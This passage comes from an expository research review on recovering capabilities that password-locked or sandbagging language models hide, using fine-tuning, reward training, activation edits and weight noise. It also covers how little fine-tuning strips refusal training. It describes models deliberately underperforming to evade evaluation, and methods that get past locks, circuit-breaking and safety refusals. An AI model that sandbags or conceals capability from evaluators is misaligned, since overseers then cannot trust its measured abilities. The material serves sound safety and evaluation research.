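All of these models learned their skills before they were locked. If such locks are as shallow as Greenblatt and colleagues feared, unlocking might just return the model to its earlier state. Successful unlocking would then be weak evidence about whether fine-tuning could recover a capability that had been hidden throughout a model's training.

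To test this, they used the small digit task described earlier, in which the lock hides 16 of 32 functions. The models are transformers (the usual design for language models) with 18 million weights, small enough to train from scratch many times. Some trained on the locked data from the start. Others first learned to apply all 32 functions correctly and then learned the lock by fine-tuning on either 12,500 or 200,000 examples.

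The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations as the others to reach the same accuracy. Among the others, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock. Every model eventually unlocked, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider the number of demonstrations small overall.

A model locked from the start has no unlocked state to return to, so returning to an earlier state can't fully explain why unlocking is easy. The objection was partly right, though, because locks added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. If the same factor held for large models, a task that now takes four demonstrations would take eight to sixteen, which is hardly an obstacle. But the factor for large models can't be inferred from an 18-million-weight model, and Greenblatt and colleagues lacked the computing power to train large models with a lock from the start.

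The small task also makes it harder to tell elicitation from reteaching. If each problem applies two functions, as in the earlier example, then 256 demonstrations show each of the 32 functions about 16 times, along with its input and output digits. That might be enough to teach some of the functions from scratch. Testing this would require giving the same demonstrations to a model that had learned only the 16 visible functions. The comparison between locks holds without this control, because every model received the same kind of demonstrations. But the mathematics result, in which eight solutions unlocked the whole range of problems, is much better evidence that a capability was stored.

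The models locked from the start also trained on correct answers whenever the password was present. The test therefore varies when the model learned the lock, but it doesn't cover a model that has to work out good answers it wasn't trained on. Roger and Greenblatt nevertheless make the untested prediction that 100 ideal demonstrations would likely close 95% of the gap even for a scheming model, on tasks as narrow as these mathematics problems and for models of roughly the current design.

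### Later results

In slides from November 2024, Krasheninnikov says the results justify a "moderate update" toward thinking that sandbagging is less likely to succeed on tasks where evaluators have good demonstrations. The largest locked models in the 2024 study had about seven billion weights, which left open whether larger models would be harder to unlock.

Le and colleagues found no sign in 2026 that larger models recover less. They fine-tuned eleven locked models from three families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, on school science questions. Each model's average recovery fraction was between 0.90 and 1.03, where a value above 1 means the model did better than it had with its password. The 32-billion-weight model recovered fully in all three runs, and the lowest averages came from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which are among the smaller models. These figures measure how much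 of the capability comes back, but they don't show whether a single example would be enough.

Taylor and colleagues also report that training restored hidden performance in their locked models, which have 70 billion parameters. In some cases one demonstration was enough. They too warn that models that sandbag for other reasons may be harder to unlock.

Fine-tuning can also fail to recover a capability that the model still has. Le and colleagues took a password-locked model and added circuit-breaking, training that scrambles the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered no more than 19% of the gap. With the password, the model still scored within four percentage points of the original, and removing the weights added by the extra training restored the ordinary lock, which fine-tuning easily overcomes.

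## Recovery by reward without correct answers to copy

An evaluator can often recognise a good answer without being able to write one, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried to unlock their models by reinforcement learning, using no demonstrations and only a score of 1 or 0 for each answer. This restored most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques, but it stalled when the model's answers without the password were too poor.

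### Expert iteration and DPO

Expert iteration alternates between sampling answers and supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the locked model, without the password, writes one answer to each of 640 problems. A program scores the answers, and the model trains on the best 64 as if they were demonstrations. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds, for a total of 32,000 answers.

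The choice among equally good answers is random. A model that gets 1% of problems right will produce about six correct answers in a round, so randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 of the 64 places in the training set. The set is still about 10% correct, ten times the model's own rate. Once the model gets 10% of problems right, it produces enough correct answers to fill all 64 places.

The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers. The model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and training uses only the pairs in which one answer scored higher than the other. For each pair, the loss is

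loss = −log σ(β × [change in log-probability of the better answer − change in log-probability of the worse answer])

The changes are relative to the model at the start of the round, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.1 here). Reducing the loss makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In iterated DPO, the updated model writes new answer pairs each round, for 12 rounds and 26,400 answers in total.

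Greenblatt and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had difficulty getting it to work. Each reinforcement learning run took about three times as long as a run on demonstrations.

### Where it worked

Both iterated methods recovered most of the accuracy in programming and critiques for models locked to imitate Pythia-1B. They did worse in mathematics, where Pythia-1B is very bad. They failed on models locked to emit tokens from a fixed random distribution, except for one that rose above chance after the first round of DPO. Greenblatt and colleagues found this exception very surprising and suspect it is related to how training on a few weak answers slightly unlocks some models.

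Roger and Greenblatt conclude that reinforcement learning fails only when the weak policy is very bad. Even so, the quality of the weak policy matters much more for reinforcement learning than for training on demonstrations, since a few demonstrations unlocked the random-token models almost as easily as the others.

Where reward worked, it probably elicited the capability rather than retaught it. The model trained only on its own answers, so the scores were its only outside information about which answers were right. A score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so a full run of expert iteration supplies at most 32,000 bits, or four kilobytes, which is very little to learn programming from. This doesn't prove that the capability was already there, because programs have learned to play Go extremely well from little more than the rules and the results of games, though they needed an enormous number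 of games.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, which made learning somewhat faster. For programs, another language model gave the partial credit by rating how correct the code looked. Accuracy eventually fell under this reward because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

### The arithmetic of exploration

Reward can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it. If each answer is correct with probability p, a round of expert iteration with 640 answers has a (1 − p)^640 chance of containing no correct ones. For DPO, a pair is useful only if exactly one of its answers is correct, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

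| Chance that an answer is correct | Expected correct answers among 640 | Chance of no correct answer among 640 | Expected useful pairs among 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | almost zero | 198 |
| 1% | 6.4 | 0.2% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 0.64 | 53% | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.064 | 94% | 0.2 |

If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, nearly every round of training has correct answers to reward, and each improvement leads to more of them in the next round. At 0.01%, all 50 rounds together would produce about three correct answers, each in a training set with 63 wrong ones. This kind of training can't recover a capability if the model never produces its better answers.

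A lack of correct answers doesn't fully explain the poor results in mathematics. If the locked model's accuracy of about 3% held for sampled answers, each round would contain about 19 correct ones. Greenblatt and colleagues say that the model fails to find good solutions, and one possible reason is that many of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If the right answer to a problem is 2, faulty algebra that happens to end in 2 gets full reward, and training then reinforces it. A faulty program is much less likely to pass its tests by luck.

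A short supervised stage before reinforcement learning can raise the rate at which the model initially produces good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but still mediocre, and then switched to reinforcement learning. This often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The mediocre answers only had to get the model to produce good ones often enough for them to be rewarded. Stopping the supervised stage before accuracy on test problems peaked worked best. They don't say why, but longer imitation may make the model's answers too uniform, leaving few differences to reward.

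### Does reward add abilities?

Developers now train ordinary models in much the same way, using problems whose answers a program can check. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can greatly raise scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. Without a password to unlock such a model, researchers cannot directly measure what it could do before this training.

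Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used repeated attempts as a substitute. Their measure, pass@k, is the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92%. If reinforcement learning taught models to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should still outperform the base model (the model before this training) when both get many attempts.

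In the tests, trained models scored higher at small k, but base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. The pattern held for several model families and for mathematics, programming and problems with images.

To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

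Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and these looked like answers it was already likely to produce. This second result is weaker evidence because it comes from only two competition problems.

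By contrast, a model trained to copy long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k tested. This would be expected if demonstrations can teach capabilities a model lacks, while reward mostly draws out those it already has.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern. Training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633.

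### Objections to pass@k

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If just one is correct, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. Those losses could hide a smaller number of new abilities.

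Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of this. Early in training, it began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. On two hard benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass over the training problems to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

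This shows that the decline isn't inevitable, but it is weaker evidence of new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably just solved rarely. On problems with no correct samples, training could only make wrong answers less likely. The probability they lost had to go to other answers, and whatever made some of those correct must have come largely from the model itself. So reward can work without a correct answer to reinforce, as long as the model can already produce better answers when the wrong ones become less likely.

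*KARL* (2026) reports gains from training a model to search for information. After three rounds of training, the model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. The report takes this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what the base model knew. But sixteen attempts is a small number for this comparison, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained models.

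There is no clearly correct number of attempts to allow when testing what a model can do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this includes almost every problem, because a language model normally gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any correct answer by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. That is reasonable, but it makes "new ability" a matter of degree, as "far less training" does in the definition of a stored capability.

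The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it complete longer chains of reasoning that the base model could not. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but its ability to solve the whole problem is, for practical purposes, new. The gain would appear as expansion if measured by pass@k on whole problems, but as greater reliability if the steps were tested separately.

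### Rewards that carry no information

Removing the information from the reward is a more direct way to find out what reward adds. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by a simulated coin toss. Its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched selected wrong labels raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

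Random rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct far more often than the rest, and training with random rewards eventually raised their share to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, so the model already had much of the ability that training brought out.

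Another experiment by the same group makes ordinary scores look even less reliable. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's accuracy by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed gains in reasoning should at least exceed what ordinary prompting achieves without training.

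It is less clear why random rewards work, since the pushes toward and away from each answer should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They calculate that clipping leaves a net push toward behaviour that was already likely. That push helps a model whose most likely habits are good. Without clipping, the gains became a matter of chance. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

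Some of what the training brought out may have been memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each of the 500 problems and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a competition held after the models' training data ended. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, and maintains that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's. If memorisation explains the gains, the training still elicited something stored, but it was a list of answers rather than mathematical ability. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

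In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to avoid memorised answers. They also applied the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in its original training, to compare how the model responded as it learned more. The table gives the average gain in percentage points for three checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B.

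| Checkpoint | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of the next stage, on more selective data | large | 26.8 |

At the end of pretraining, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems. Training it for 500 steps with correct rewards raised its accuracy to an average of 82%, but the same training did almost nothing for the early checkpoint. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy also improved by very different amounts, with best runs of 8.5% and 55%.

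This is close to the comparison needed to show that a capability was stored, since the model's design and the reinforcement learning were the same. But the early checkpoint had also learned less about everything else. It may have failed because it almost never produced a correct answer for training to reward. If so, we can infer little from the experiment about how many demonstrations it would have needed.

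The gains from random rewards are harder to interpret because they varied widely. Four of the eight runs at the third checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from that later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. An evaluator couldn't just keep the best run, because choosing it requires checking answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were meant to exclude.

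In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23%. The training data contained no mathematics, so the skill must already have been in the model. They allow that the training may only have taught the model to choose its words in a way that produces correct answers more reliably.

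## What changes inside the network when a capability is locked

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, so some of the recovered skill could have come from the training itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining what the network computes while a capability is locked. In many cases they can then restore the capability without training the model.

A language model's network is a stack of layers, about 30 in a model with seven billion weights. Each layer takes in numbers, called activations, from the layers before it and uses them to calculate new ones, which it passes on. Unlike the weights, activations change with the prompt.

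### A wrapper around a working skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied fine-tuning on tasks so simple that they knew what a model should compute. They trained small models to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a.

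A model being fine-tuned to count b's could learn to count them directly, or it could keep counting a's and add one. This shortcut works only when a string has exactly one more b than a. Both methods give 3 for abbab, but for aaab, which has one b, the shortcut gives 4. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings with that pattern, so they had probably learned the shortcut. They also got much worse at counting a's, and anyone who saw only their answers might have concluded that they had lost that skill.

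Jain and colleagues argue that the ability to count a's was still there under a "wrapper", a small learned step that changes the output of an otherwise intact capability. Their most direct evidence comes from deleting neurons, the small units that make up a layer. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the models worse at the new task. They picked those neurons by looking for deletions that improved the counting of a's. But so few deletions can't create a counting procedure from nothing, so the procedure must have survived the fine-tuning.

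A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some quantity. In most cases, linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations about as well as from the original model's. This is weaker evidence on its own, because fitting a probe is a kind of training and the probe may do part of the counting.

Retraining gave a less dramatic result. The models needed about 3,000 updates to count a's perfectly again, while comparison models that had originally learned to count b's needed about 4,500 updates and a higher learning rate. When the original training had also included plenty of b's, the models regained the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 updates.

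Fine-tuning doesn't always leave the old skill intact. The wrapper was clearest when the learning rate was a hundredth of the original. When it was a tenth, the probes sometimes found less of the old count. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a network whose weights came directly from a computer program, so they knew exactly how it counted. At the lower rate, the network still relied on the a's when it was supposed to count b's. This changed only when they combined the higher rate with strings that lacked the pattern.

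Their experiment with plot twists is more realistic. In two of its six versions, fine-tuning cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never been trained on twists. After 30 updates of retraining, these two models wrote twists in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. The control took about 3,000 updates to catch up. The other four versions still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining, so they had less to recover.

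None of these models had a password, but a password lock could work the same way, as a small step that spoils good answers unless the password is present. That would explain why a few demonstrations are often enough to remove the lock.

### Setting one coordinate

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. We can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

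Le and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that separates a locked model's good behaviour from its bad behaviour. They ran the model on about 40 questions, once with the password and once without, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they averaged the recordings for each condition and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction v. (Earlier work had found a direction that governs refusal in much the same way.)

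They then ran the model without the password on new questions and edited its residual stream as it worked. They call the edit a reference graft:

h → h − (h · v)v + t\*v

Here h is the residual stream, h · v is its coordinate along v, and t\* is the average coordinate when the password is present. The graft replaces the locked coordinate with this "honest" value, where "honest" means only that the model is answering as well as it can, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if v points along the first axis, t\* is 68 and the stream has only two numbers, (−28, 5), the graft changes it to (68, 5). The graft uses the same t\* for every question and doesn't change the weights.

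The graft recovered on average 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on Le and colleagues' eleven password-locked models, which have up to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered about as much, while edits along random directions recovered at most 1%. These tests used multiple-choice school science questions.

These results came from editing five layers per model. A search procedure added the layers one at a time, choosing whichever brought the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones, which doesn't require an answer key. Editing five layers picked at random recovered 74% to 82% in the three locked models that Le and colleagues checked. Editing more layers could reduce recovery. In Llama-3-8B, editing the five selected layers recovered everything, but editing all the layers in the search range recovered only 45%.

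In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate is about −28 when the model is locked and 68 when it is unlocked. As the researchers raised it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. The midpoint of the rise was near 31, about 61% of the way along.

This explains why removing the coordinate often fails. Setting it to zero moves it only 29% of the way from −28 to 68, and recovered about a third of the gap on average, with large differences between runs. In the 32-billion-weight model, setting the coordinate to zero recovered 6% of the gap and the graft recovered 94%. In Gemma-2-27B, both recovered all of it. Le and colleagues think earlier attempts to unlock models by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream failed because they didn't get the coordinate to its honest value. However, they measured the threshold in only one small model,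 over three runs.

### Which layers work

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tried to explain why the choice of layer matters so much. They tested single-layer grafts in three models with seven or eight billion weights, and counted a run as a success if the graft recovered at least 70% of the gap.

| How they made the model underperform | Runs | Successes |
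|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning with a password | 15 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 | 13 |
| Circuit-breaking on top of a password lock | 15 | 0 |

In models that were not circuit-broken, the graft succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. When the researchers reused the same directions and layers on a second set of science questions, 25 runs succeeded and median recovery fell to 82%.

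They propose that early layers set the coordinate to its locked value and a later layer uses it in settling on an answer. After that, the answer is in other parts of the residual stream, so changing the coordinate has no effect. A graft at layer ℓ should therefore work if

last layer that sets the locked value ≤ ℓ ≤ first layer that settles the answer

Tan and colleagues compare this to an exam sheet with a sticky note telling the student to answer badly. Erasing the note helps only if nobody rewrites it and the student hasn't answered yet.

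To test the rule, they measured where the lock pushed hardest on the coordinate and where the residual streams began to cluster by the letter the model would choose. In one Llama-3-8B run, the push was strongest at layer 15 and the answer settled around layer 22. A single graft worked anywhere from layer 11 to layer 19. In one Qwen2.5-7B run, the layers were still pushing the coordinate toward its locked value after the answer had started to settle, so the rule predicted that grafting a single layer would not be enough. Grafting one layer recovered 44% of the gap, grafting five recovered 76%, and grafting every layer in the range recovered 95%.

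The evidence for the lower limit is fairly good. Across the 33 runs, the layer with the strongest push predicted the best layer for the graft, with a correlation of 0.84. The evidence for the upper limit is much weaker. In three of the Mistral-7B runs, the graft worked only about eleven layers after the estimated point at which the answer settled, where it should fail under the rule. In another run, the estimates left a window of ten layers, but no single graft worked. The estimates may be wrong rather than the rule, but an auditor would have to rely on them.

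### Locks that rewrite every layer

The single-layer graft failed against circuit-breaking in all 15 runs, with a median recovery of 2%. To apply circuit-breaking, Tan and colleagues further trained a model that already had an ordinary password lock. This training pushed the residual stream in the middle half of the network away from its original direction when the password was missing, and kept it as close to the original as possible when the password was present. The lock therefore no longer depends on one coordinate, and after an edit at one layer, the other layers can disrupt the stream again.

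More complicated edits didn't help in Le and colleagues' experiments. They fitted a map from the locked activations to the honest ones that matched the important coordinate almost perfectly, but it recovered nothing. They conclude only that later layers undo the fixed edits they tested. They note that stronger attacks, tailored to each input, get past circuit-breaking when developers use it to block harmful requests.

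Tan and colleagues bypassed the lock with a context graft. When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. The keys determine how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the values are the information they receive from it. The researchers ran the model on the password, saved the keys and values from every layer, and inserted them while the model processed a question without the password. This restored full performance in the circuit-broken models.

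They prove mathematically that this must happen, because with those keys and values in place, the question goes through the same computation as if the password had been in the prompt. This limits what the experiment adds, since it amounts to giving the model its password in another way.

Surprisingly, wrong passwords worked too. The real password was DEPLOYMENT-7731 between vertical bars. Keys and values from DEPLOYMENT-0000 or GALVANIZE-9137, also between bars, recovered just as much. Removing the bars from the real password lowered recovery to 60–70%. By the same proof, typing either wrong password would also have unlocked the model.

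This is probably because these locks were trained only on prompts with the real password or no password. Greenblatt and colleagues put wrong passwords in most of their weak examples to prevent this. So the context graft shows that circuit-breaking leaves the capability in place, but it doesn't show that an auditor could get past a lock that rejects wrong passwords.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery. Le and colleagues applied their original graft to a circuit-broken model that another group released. The graft recovered 89% of the gap when they took the highest-scoring answer letter as the model's answer. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they put the real recovery at 35%.

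### Getting the honest examples

The graft requires only a few recordings of the model at its best, but an auditor may not have any. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, two pairs of honest and locked recordings recovered 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it.

The examples used to find the direction can also come from a different subject than the one being unlocked. Le and colleagues trained locks that each covered both school science and hazardous biology, found the direction using only the science questions, and used it to restore the biology answers. In models with up to 14 billion weights, this worked about as well as using examples from the same subject. An auditor who could get honest answers to harmless questions might therefore be able to uncover dangerous knowledge. Transfer between separately trained locks was only partial, at 48% to 76%.

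A direction found for one method of hiding a capability doesn't work on another. The directions for prompted and fine-tuned underperformance were nearly at right angles, and a graft built from the prompted kind recovered about 0% of the performance hidden by a fine-tuned lock. So an auditor can't tell a model to answer badly, find the direction and use it to undo a hidden lock. When Le and colleagues used a safe task to estimate the direction without the password, they recovered about 28% on the dangerous task.

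Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. The graft also worked on three models specialised for programming, with average recovery between 92% and 105%. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered only 39% of the hidden programming ability and damaged the model's performance with the password. In another test, reinforcement learning had spread the underperformance across a whole written answer, and in three of four runs the grafts failed unless they damaged the text.

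Both graft papers are preprints by the same three researchers, who also built most of the locked models. The graft recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two locked Mistral models from another group, but only 44% on a Gemma model from that group. Tan and colleagues also cite two other 2026 studies that unlocked models with small edits across several layers.

### Adding noise to the weights

In a cruder approach, Tice and colleagues added a random number to every weight, tested the model, and repeated this with stronger noise. Noise should make an ordinary model perform worse, so a clear improvement suggests that the model had a capability it wasn't expressing. They tried 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and divided the best score by the score without noise.

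This ratio was 3.1 for Mistral-7B with a password lock on hazardous knowledge, and it averaged 5.0 for a locked DeepSeek model on grade-school mathematics. With the password present, the ratios were 1.01 and 1.00. Noise also helped Mistral Large in a test where it was told to do its best but saw a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved about 67% of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all of them.

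A ratio can look impressive when the starting score is low. If a locked model gets 2% of questions right, a ratio of 5 means it reaches 10%, which could be a small part of its hidden ability. On questions with four options, noise that reduces the model to guessing could also raise its score from 8% to 25%, a ratio of about 3.

Le and colleagues measured the recovery fraction instead, and noise recovered at most 3% of the gap in any of their eleven models. If a model scores 2% when locked and nearly 100% when unlocked, random guessing would recover almost a quarter of the gap, so the noise in these tests must have left the locks almost undisturbed.

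Tice and colleagues tested only two password-locked models, and they note that noise works only if it damages the underperformance more than the skill. The improvements they found are still evidence of hidden ability, but the later failures show that an evaluator can conclude very little from a lack of improvement.

### Switching off attention heads

Each layer contains several attention heads, which take in different information from other tokens. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from brain research to study how these heads work together. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together over 400 questions, linked the top quarter of pairs, and sorted the heads into closely linked groups.

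When the prompt told a model to answer badly, attention heads had fewer links within their groups in all four models and with all four grouping methods. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points of all possible links, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This raised the accuracy of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by 12 to 18 points on more than 13,000 questions, depending on how they measured similarity. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The affected heads therefore seem to contribute to underperformance caused by a prompt.

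The method did much less for trained locks. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-locked Mistral models, assuming that the auditor didn't have the password. To approximate honest behaviour, they used prefilling, which means they wrote the opening words of the model's answer to commit it to a correct one. Prefilling alone brought accuracy to 57% in one model and 50% in the other. Switching off the selected heads as well added at most half a percentage point, or at most 1.4 points when they used five worked examples in the prompt instead of prefilling.

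Training small adjustments to the selected heads on correct answers produced larger gains over ordinary fine-tuning, bringing both models to about 52%. But it is again unclear what the training supplied, and prefilling had done about as well without any training. Adding noise to the weights left both models at about 16%.

### What unchanged weights prove

A reference graft contains no information about which answer is right, because it sets the same coordinate to the same value whether the right answer is A or D. If the graft makes the model answer thousands of different questions correctly, the weights must already be able to compute those answers. A few fine-tuning demonstrations can't contain all those answers either, but using a graft avoids the question of what the demonstrations might have taught the model.

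The strength of this argument depends on how the model answered while locked. In Tan and colleagues' tests, models with fine-tuned password locks scored between 0% and 4% without the password. This is so far below chance that their wrong answers already showed they knew the right ones. The graft shows that a small change makes them use that knowledge to answer correctly.

Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning provide stronger evidence. In ten of the 15 runs, the locked model gave the same letter for every test question, so its answers gave no information about what knowledge it stored. A single graft still succeeded in nine of the ten. In the five Llama-3-8B runs, accuracy rose from 26% to about 90%. A fixed edit can't turn one repeated letter into hundreds of correct choices unless the network is still computing the answers or needs only that edit to compute them.

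The direction v can't have supplied the knowledge of hazardous biology, even though it was fitted to data and its thousands of numbers could in principle contain a lot of information. It was fitted without correct answers, and a direction derived from school science worked for hazardous biology. Random directions failed, so it is also unlikely that almost any disturbance would have worked.

The noise experiments support the same conclusion, even though they change the weights. The random numbers contain no information about the task. Keeping the best of 500 noisy versions adds only about nine bits, which is far too little to teach a model mathematics.

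Giving a password-locked model its password already proves that it can compute the answers. The graft is more useful as evidence that unlocking doesn't have to rebuild anything. It could also reveal a capability that no reasonable prompt brings out. The model would then store that capability but not possess it in the sense used by Greenblatt and colleagues.

The circuit-broken models show that a capability can be present even when an edit fails to recover it. They also show that the amount of retraining needed to recover a capability is an imperfect test of whether it was stored. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model clearly holds the skill in its weights, yet fine-tuning recovered little of it, as described earlier. Slow relearning may therefore only mean that the lock is hard to remove, although quick relearning can still be good evidence that a capability was stored.

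## Capabilities that remain after refusal training

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. Unlike a password-locked model, a model trained this way declines openly instead of answering badly. A developer who kept a copy from before refusal training can also test what the model could do, because that training comes after the model has learned most of what it knows.

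There is therefore less doubt that the capability once existed. It is harder to find out whether refusal training removed part of it, and whether the model answers as well as it used to once it stops refusing. Researchers have often measured only the model's compliance rate, which is not enough to determine either.

### How little training weakens refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested each model on 330 other harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

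They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary data. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table shows harmfulness rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
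| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

In another experiment, the training set was ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged the model to put obedience first. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% in Llama.

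The content of the harmful answers must have come mostly from the models, because ten examples can't supply answers to requests in 11 categories, and the obedience examples contained no harmful answers. But a rating of 5 means only that an answer seriously violates the usage policy, so incorrect instructions that would never work could still get a 5.

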